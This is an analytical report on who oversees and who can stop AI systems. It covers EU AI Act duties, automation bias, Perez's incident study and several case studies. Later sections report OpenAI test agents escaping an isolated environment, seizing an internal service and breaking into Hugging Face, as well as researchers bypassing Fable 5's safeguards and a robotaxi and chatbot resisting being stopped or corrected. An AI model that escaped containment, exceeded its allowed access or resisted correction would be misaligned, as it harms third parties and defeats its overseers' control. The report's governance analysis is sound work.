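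Such controls complement a named overseer more than they replace one. Software can block unregistered models and suspend a registered one when its error rate passes a limit. Somebody still has to set the limit, handle the cases it does not cover and decide when the model may run again.

### Who has filled these roles

There is little evidence of how many organisations have adopted any of this. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes the practices of a small group of organisations. As standard practice, all of them had people review AI outputs at defined points before anyone acted on them, in some cases because law or company policy required it. Most respondents, however, said that their organisation was losing skills to AI or was doing nothing to manage the effect. Among the exceptions, one organisation had created AI-trainer roles, another had new hybrid roles and a third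 monitored its staff for loss of skill. The group is too small to show how common human review is in other organisations, or how many of them have posts or programmes to keep reviewers competent.

Some US health systems have appointed a chief health AI officer, a senior executive responsible for AI across the organisation. Each health system still has to decide whom the officer reports to, what would lead the officer to suspend a tool, and who would approve its return. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design a tool's kill switch before launching the tool. This is sensible because a hospital that plans the switch early can also plan how staff will manage without the tool.

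There appear to be no outcome data for any of these roles, and no published comparison of errors caught or harm prevented between organisations with a standing oversight team and similar ones without. A hospital group could produce some evidence fairly cheaply by appointing a quality analyst in half of its emergency departments and, a year later, using planted errors to compare detection rates between the two halves.

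### Dedicated and part-time overseers

An organisation that wants named overseers must decide whether oversight should be their whole job. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), overseers are typically either experts in the field where the AI works or people specially trained to detect AI failures. A part-time overseer is usually an expert in the field, such as a senior triage nurse who sees the patient as well as the dashboard.

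Expertise does not help much without time and a clear task. Faas and colleagues asked computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests in their own fields. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline grades, and they wanted to be told clearly what they were responsible for and to have contact with other overseers. The study used short workshops and did not observe people at work, but a nurse who oversees a tool between patients is likely to be just as short of time. A dedicated analyst could help by telling the nurse which kinds of patient the tool most often gets wrong.

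Dedicated overseers can more easily be independent, because they can report to someone outside the department and have no patients waiting. The organisation also has more freedom in choosing them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) mentions, as one common remedy for biased decisions, testing people's susceptibility to bias before selecting them. A hospital could do this when hiring an analyst, but it could hardly choose all its triage nurses that way. The EU's AI Act allows either arrangement, provided that deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and support them.

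A dedicated oversight post can be dull. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can make the work monotonous and detach experts from what they are good at. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) notes that people who supervise complex systems in nuclear power and aerospace tend to have interesting, well-paid jobs, whereas factory workers who oversee automated machines often earn less and are harder to recruit. It sees a similar range emerging in work with generative AI, from tedious checking of content to skilled troubleshooting. A company that creates a low-paid, full-time checking job may therefore struggle to fill it, and Bainbridge's doubts about sustained monitoring apply to whoever takes it.

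Cost also depends on which of the three functions the person performs. A triage tool runs 168 hours a week, so keeping a dedicated person on duty to stop it would take more than four full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. Giving that job to the duty manager, who is already there, would require no extra staff. Studying overrides and planting errors can wait for office hours, so one analyst can do both for the whole hospital. Workarounds do not need constant observation either, but the observer must sometimes come in at night, when staff may work differently.

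A mixture therefore makes the most sense for the hospital. The duty manager should keep the power to suspend the tool as part of the existing job. The quality analyst should have a dedicated post and report to the medical director, who is not responsible for the emergency department's waiting times. The workflow observer could be an experienced nurse from another ward who knows what normal work looks like and does not depend on the department's manager for shifts or promotion. This role would take a day or two a week. If the duty manager suspends the tool, the medical director should decide in writing when to restore it, after hearing from the analyst and the observer.

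## The EU AI Act's rules on who oversees and who can stop

The EU's AI Act will make parts of standing human oversight compulsory. Organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to appoint competent overseers and suspend a system when they have reason to think it puts people at risk. The Act also mentions automation bias, but does not require anyone to measure it. None of these duties applies yet; under an amendment made in July 2026, they start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

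The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for anything other than private purposes. A bank that builds a scoring tool for its own loans is both a provider and a deployer.

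A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review notes that these purposes include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or helps keep such a product safe. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

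### What providers must build

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
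- remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider has to do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider of a simple tool could argue that it has to do less. The safe state depends on the system. A robot arm can stop moving, but a credit-scoring tool that stops halfway through a batch must not leave the remaining applicants with automatic rejections.

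Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law. The exception could therefore remove the check where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

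The article is unclear on whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews the other's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided. A parallel check avoids bias from the first judgement, and the word "separately" seems to fit it better.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

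If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the regulator and either the provider or the distributor. After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulators.

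This trigger applies earlier than the "imminent danger" threshold in most stop-work rules, but it covers only risks that arise when staff follow the instructions. If the instructions require loan officers to check every rejection and they click through without reading, the bank breaches its duty to follow the instructions, but it is less clear that it must suspend the tool. Widespread automation bias may therefore breach the Act without triggering the duty to stop.

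### A bank's credit-scoring tool

Suppose a software company sells a bank a tool that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting anyone below 40. A loan officer makes the final decision.

| Matter | Software company (provider) | Bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding scores | Explains the tool's limits and helps officers interpret a score | Chooses competent officers and trains them |
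| Automation bias | Designs the tool and its instructions so that officers can stay aware of it | Has no explicit duty |
| Overriding a score | Builds in a way to do it | Gives officers the authority to do it |
| Stopping the tool | Builds a stop function that leaves applications in a safe state | Suspends use and reports the risk |
| Records | Makes the tool log its operation | Keeps the logs it controls |
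| Applicants | Has no direct duty under Article 14 or 26 | Tells them that it uses the tool, and checks that the data it controls is relevant and representative |

An analyst at the bank finds that the tool treats months on maternity pay as a fall in income, and scores women returning from leave about 15 points too low. The officers have used the tool as instructed, so the bank has reason to consider that using it this way may discriminate against women. It must suspend the tool, rather than just tell officers to be careful with these applicants, and inform the regulator and the software company (or the distributor).

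If a bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats its monitoring obligation as fulfilled. The better reading is that the bank must still suspend a risky tool, because the exception mentions only monitoring. A bank might argue that the exception also covers suspension, since both duties appear in the same subparagraph.

The loan officer's role also matters under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the test is whether the final decision on the loan was decisively based on the score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under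 the GDPR even when Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are followed. The bank could train its officers and let them override the score, and still breach the GDPR if they let the score decide.

### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 mentions automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, and the Act offers little explanation. An earlier European Parliament opinion cited experiments on automation bias and called for appropriate training, but the final recitals, which explain the law's purpose, do not discuss it.

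They mainly criticize the Act for placing the explicit duty on the provider when many causes of the bias lie with the deployer. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability, the social environment and interface design. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank decides how many applications an officer must process in a day. If the bank sets that number too high, an on-screen warning will not give the officer time to read the files.

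Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for reading the two articles together. The "competence, training and support" in Article 26 would then include countering automation bias wherever the deployer controls its causes. This reading is sensible, but a bank facing a fine would point out that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

Even the provider's duty is unclear. A provider might think a paragraph in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this view because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Or the provider might protect itself by designing the tool to encourage overrides, which would harm the bank and its applicants whenever an officer wrongly rejected a correct score. Article 14 does not require anyone to guard against algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

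Some tools are exempt from both articles. A provider may decide for itself that a system used for an Annex III purpose poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. A teacher might still change a mark because such a tool flagged it. The provider has to document its reasoning, and regulators can ask to see it, but nobody reviews it before the tool goes on sale.

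### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Awareness is a state of mind, and an officer can know about automation bias and still accept a bad score. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of the bias could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty. But a single decision will rarely prove the bias, and re-creating the working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the time stamps on decisions. If an officer confirmed 40 rejections in 20 minutes, for example, an expert could reasonably doubt that the officer had read the files.

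There may also be no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. In an example the two scholars borrow from research on hiring, the provider of a selection tool sets a fairness threshold that requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but the overseer may still judge the result fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such figures. Without a way to establish that the output was wrong, nobody can show that the overseer should have rejected it.

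Planted errors, such as a fictitious application with a zero missing from the income, would solve part of this problem. They would cost less than reconstructing the work after a lawsuit and produce evidence while the bank could still change the officers' workload. They would not settle disputes about fairness, where the bank, the provider and a court may disagree about the correct answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. Psychologists could then update the remedies without a change in the law. But a checklist would help only if it covered the deployer's choices as well as the provider's.

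### The EDPS on assumptions about overseers

The 2025 EDPS report covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI, and it offers no legal interpretation. But its examples suggest how an organisation could satisfy much of Article 14 and still have poor oversight.

People who are allowed to override a system are not always able to do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change a person's category, but they were overworked, had too little training and lacked clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Other overseers have no power to override the system. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students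 received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

Overseers may also lack a reason to intervene. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many employees sent out automated debt notices without proper review because management had set volume targets. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, professionals tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

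The EDPS doubts that explanations always help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, and cites other research in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice. Because Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, many providers will probably add explanations. An explanation that makes a bad score look reasonable is worse than none, so providers should test their explanations on wrong outputs.

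A system will not necessarily hand difficult cases to a person. The EDPS wants systems to check whether they can do a task reliably and to alert a person when they cannot. The credit-scoring tool could withhold its score when an applicant's stated income conflicts with the bank's records.

Human oversight does not make a defective system acceptable. The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology and says its developers relied on doctors to catch unsafe cancer treatment recommendations. The source for this case is a blog post, so it is weak evidence, but the principle does not depend on it. The EDPS would reject some systems outright, including emotion recognition in recruitment.

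Its practical measures mostly concern the deployer. Organisations should give overseers enough time and train them on real examples of the system failing. Research suggests that such training can reduce automation bias. When an overseer misses something, the organisation should investigate the alerts, procedures and workload before blaming the person. External auditors should check how far staff depend on the system. One audit found that Spanish police followed the ratings of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like an override rate, that figure alone cannot show whether the police deferred too readily.

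When there are too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases. Sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and it helps people outside the sample only if the organisation uses the findings to correct their cases too. The EDPS also recommends giving those affected an easy way to report mistakes. For example, a woman whose maternity pay has lowered her credit score may well notice the mistake before the bank's analyst does.

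The report does not test these measures together. It calls for standard ways to measure how well overseers perform, which regulators would need to judge whether a bank's oversight is effective.

### Who may suspend a system, and when it may return

Article 26 places the duty to suspend on the deployer as an organisation, without specifying who may give the order. It requires overseers to have "authority" but does not specify what that authority covers. A bank could let its loan officers override individual scores and leave suspension to a committee that meets once a month. The stop button that Article 14 requires would be of little use to an officer who needed the committee's permission to press it. Neither article protects an overseer from reprisal for stopping a system, whereas the US Department of Energy's rule protects its contractors' workers from reprisal for stopping work.

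The article is also vague about how much evidence requires a suspension. It gives no error rate or number of complaints, though "reason to consider" that a system "may" present a risk sounds like a low threshold. The bank must inform the provider or distributor and the regulator "without undue delay", but the article sets no separate deadline for suspending use. It is unclear whether the bank could keep using the tool for applicants who had never taken maternity leave. The safest course would be for the bank to set its own triggers for suspension in advance and name a person who must act on them.

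Neither article covers restarting. A bank could suspend the tool on Monday and resume using it on Wednesday without a written decision, a test of the provider's fix or approval from the regulator. The American offshore rules are stricter because they let only one designated person decide to restart.

The Act does not explicitly mention workarounds either. If loan officers learn to enter maternity pay as salary to raise a score, the bank may be breaching its duty to use relevant input data. Under Article 14, oversight is also meant to address reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the Act does not require anyone to watch how the officers work.

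### Dates and standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26, originally set for 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used for credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities.

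Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. If a credit-scoring tool were first sold by November 2027 and its design stayed the same, a bank that bought a copy in 2029 would owe none of these duties. This gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make oversight easier. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

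The amendment also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of both articles. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the deployer's duty to suspend may not carry over. A separate change weakened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now help staff develop that knowledge but do not have to guarantee any particular level, although overseers of high-risk systems still need the necessary competence and training.

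Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements a provider can test. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially published, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards bodies were still developing these standards. An earlier plan, listed by Serbia's standards body, ISS, put human oversight in the same document as logging and transparency. ISS (2026) recorded a separate part for human oversight as a new project in March 2026. It had reached the draft stage by September, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

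According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft contains requirements and guidance for any sector but is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may contain little about staffing and workload at, for example, a bank that buys its AI tool. The Commission may help deployers instead, because the European Union now requires the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems to cover Article 26. Those guidelines could specify who may suspend a system, what evidence is enough to suspend it, and who decides when it returns to use.

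## Who has stopped AI systems in practice

The EU's duty to suspend risky AI systems does not apply yet, so evidence on who stops them has to come from past incidents. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026) examined 1,213 incidents and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. In the rest, a company, a regulator or a court usually stopped the system, and a built-in cutoff did so only occasionally.

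### How Perez counted stops

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 version had 1,480 entries. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and coded the other 1,400, then excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm.

The database records publicly reported harms, so it cannot be used to measure how often staff stop a system before anyone gets hurt. The 80% is therefore not an estimate of how often people fail to stop dangerous AI. If a duty manager suspends a triage tool in time, journalists are unlikely to hear about it. AI companies can also keep their own stops quiet. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back one model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April, without announcing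 either at the time. The database can include near harms that somebody interrupted, but nobody has labelled them, so their share is unknown.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of classification. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and each chose one of six outcomes without seeing the other's answer. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

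| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 6.3% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 | 2.6% |
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |

Before Perez resolved any disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents. That sounds high, but most incidents belong in the last row, so two coders who guessed would often have agreed too. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

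kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. The models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez points out that kappa looks harsh when one category dominates. This is a fair defence of the 0.46 but a weaker one of the 0.32, because the answers on feasibility were spread more evenly.

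Two models can also agree on the wrong coding. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

The 80% figure holds up fairly well despite this. It rises to 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, and to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way. It is less clear what counts as a stop. When a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, Perez counted no stop because the harm was already complete. But Perez did count a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian, and it is hard to see what separates the two cases.

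### Companies, regulators and courts

In one private decision, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. Among regulators, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and the rest on private claims.

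We learn little about overseers from these examples. Perez reports that a company withdrew its product, but not who in the company first warned of the problem or whether that person had the authority to act. A private decision could have started with a junior engineer worried about the logs, or with a chief executive who had seen the headlines.

### Missing authority and missing means

Perez also asked what could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nothing did, and found that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340 incidents a stop was available but nobody used it, and in the other 632 no stop existed.

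For those 632 incidents, Perez recorded which element was missing. In 506 it was authority, meaning that somebody could have switched the system off but no law or institution empowered anyone to require it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. In the other 126 incidents the technical means were missing, as when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras could not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

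The missing element varied with the kind of harm and with how autonomous the system was. Authority was missing in 92% of the cases of economic harm, 90% of those of societal harm and 83% of those involving information, but in only 20% of the cases of physical harm. It was the missing element in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools, 58% of those involving systems that assist a human decision, and 14% of those involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technical means, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the result for agentic systems is weaker evidence about AI agents in an office than about vehicles.

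The finding that authority was missing in most cases depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content that spreads through platforms as cases of missing authority, because the main thing missing was a legal duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases were counted as technical instead, the share in which authority was missing would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of them that way, since nobody can yet screen such content reliably in advance.

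The 340 unused stops matter more for human oversight, and Perez's counts make it possible to work out where they occurred:

| Type of system | Incidents with no stop | Stop available but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 728 | 190 (26%) |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 162 | 103 (64%) |
| Agentic systems | 82 | 47 (57%) |

When a system assisted a person's decision, the usual problem was that nobody used an existing stop. This would fit what Bainbridge and later researchers found about people who monitor machines, although Perez's data do not show why nobody acted. The percentages may also be too high. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no duty to, a coder could call that stop either available or absent. The two models coded this differently in 273 incidents, and Perez counted the stop as available where no other rule settled it.

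### More autonomy, more stops

The system was stopped in 18% of incidents involving ordinary tools, 23% of those involving systems that assist a decision and 32% of those involving agentic systems. The pattern held after adjusting for the type of harm, with the odds of a stop about three times as high for an agentic system as for an ordinary tool. Perez reports this cautiously because the coders found it hard to agree on how autonomous a system was.

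Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may really be more dangerous. Permits may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Self-driving cars count as agentic, and a regulator that has issued a testing permit can suspend it, whereas a company needs no permit to put a chatbot online.

A system resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025, the chatbot Grok kept bringing up an unrelated political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Perez used a version of the database that predates the more serious case at OpenAI in July 2026.

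### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that a stop button achieves little until somebody has settled four questions:

- **What can be stopped?** This includes where and how quickly, and what damage the stop itself might do.
- **Who may stop it?** Somebody needs the authority to act, under known conditions and possibly against other people's objections.
- **On what evidence?** The people involved need to know which signals are enough to justify a stop.
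- **Whose knowledge counts?** A stop may depend on an expert's judgement, or a bystander's may be enough.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone can see that a person is trapped, anyone may press the red stop button, and pressing it is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders spent more than twenty minutes walking past a man caught at the bottom of an escalator without pressing the button. A transit employee finally pressed it, and the man died ten days later. As the accidents at sites with stop-work policies also showed, clear rules do not guarantee that anyone will act.

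For an AI system, all four questions can be in dispute at once. Two episodes in the summer of 2026 show how.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June the company received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

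The order was aimed at only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic said the service had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The government's authority came from export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and that its exact legal basis is unstated. Anthropic complied but objected. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

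The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own case, so outsiders cannot judge whether the stop was justified. The government acted on outside researchers' findings over the objections of the developer, which knew the model best and had the most to lose from the stop.

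The restart was more orderly than the stop. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the new safeguards. The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July. A restart rule ought to require a fix and a test, then restore access in stages. No such rule existed, so Anthropic and the government had to negotiate the conditions while customers waited.

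### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual activity on the research network, and they traced it to the agents. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The activity continued until it overloaded an internal software service on 4 July. The next day OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the service, so it shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.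 Agents then found another weakness and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that the model behind the attack was still unknown. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and took its first steps to contain them. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI later deactivated the research model mainly responsible.

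Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to defend its own servers, and it could act on evidence of an intrusion regardless of who was behind it. But it could stop the agents only on its own machines. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used an openly available model on the company's own computers.

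OpenAI, by contrast, could have halted the tests at any time, and nobody disputed its right to do so, but the people on call did not think the evidence called for it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the communication between the agents was.

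The restart on 7 July may have been a worse mistake than the decision on 27 June. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. American offshore platforms have a rule that one named person must approve every restart. Such a rule would have helped here only if that person had known what the agents were doing. OpenAI could have required someone to explain the agents' behaviour, as well as repair the software they had exploited, before the tests resumed.

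### Laws that require a stop

Neither of these stops relied on a law written for stopping AI. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping rules in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

Only the EU's act, one of the Korean acts and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension when necessary. California's rule is much narrower. If a customer alters a licensed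 system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

None of the seven sets out fully how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may return to use. This matters most for AI agents, because stopping one part of an agent can leave the rest running. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If a company shuts down the server running an agent's program, someone can start it again elsewhere. If it stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. Cutting the power may destroy records investigators need, and no stop can undo a message or payment the agent has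 already sent. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

The count of seven in 40 somewhat understates the law's strength. Perez counted thirteen American chatbot statutes separately, none of which requires a stop, and counting them as one would make it seven in 28. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Regulators already have real power over these activities, as the suspension of Pony.ai's permit shows. The law is weakest for general-purpose AI, which has no comparable permit for a regulator to suspend.

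### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down.

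The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after certain incidents. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that these include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action its developer did not intend. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could also go to court. A company ordered to stop would have to preserve the model and its operating records. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for returning the system to use.

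The bill would have provided limited help in either episode. In June the government acted on a report of a way to bypass safeguards, before any completed incident, so the bill would probably not have authorised the order. In July there was an incident, but for about a week after the break-in nobody knew which company should receive an order.

The bill had not become law when Perez published the study in October 2026. The House had referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill-switch bill in mid-September. However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect that bill or two other AI bills to make progress.

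## Safety operators in self-driving test cars

A safety operator sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car, watches the road constantly and can stop the car without anyone's permission if something goes wrong. An operator in one of Uber's test cars could take control by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a red knob. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the impact.

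### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It used data from the car and video from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
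| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up at the road |
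| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

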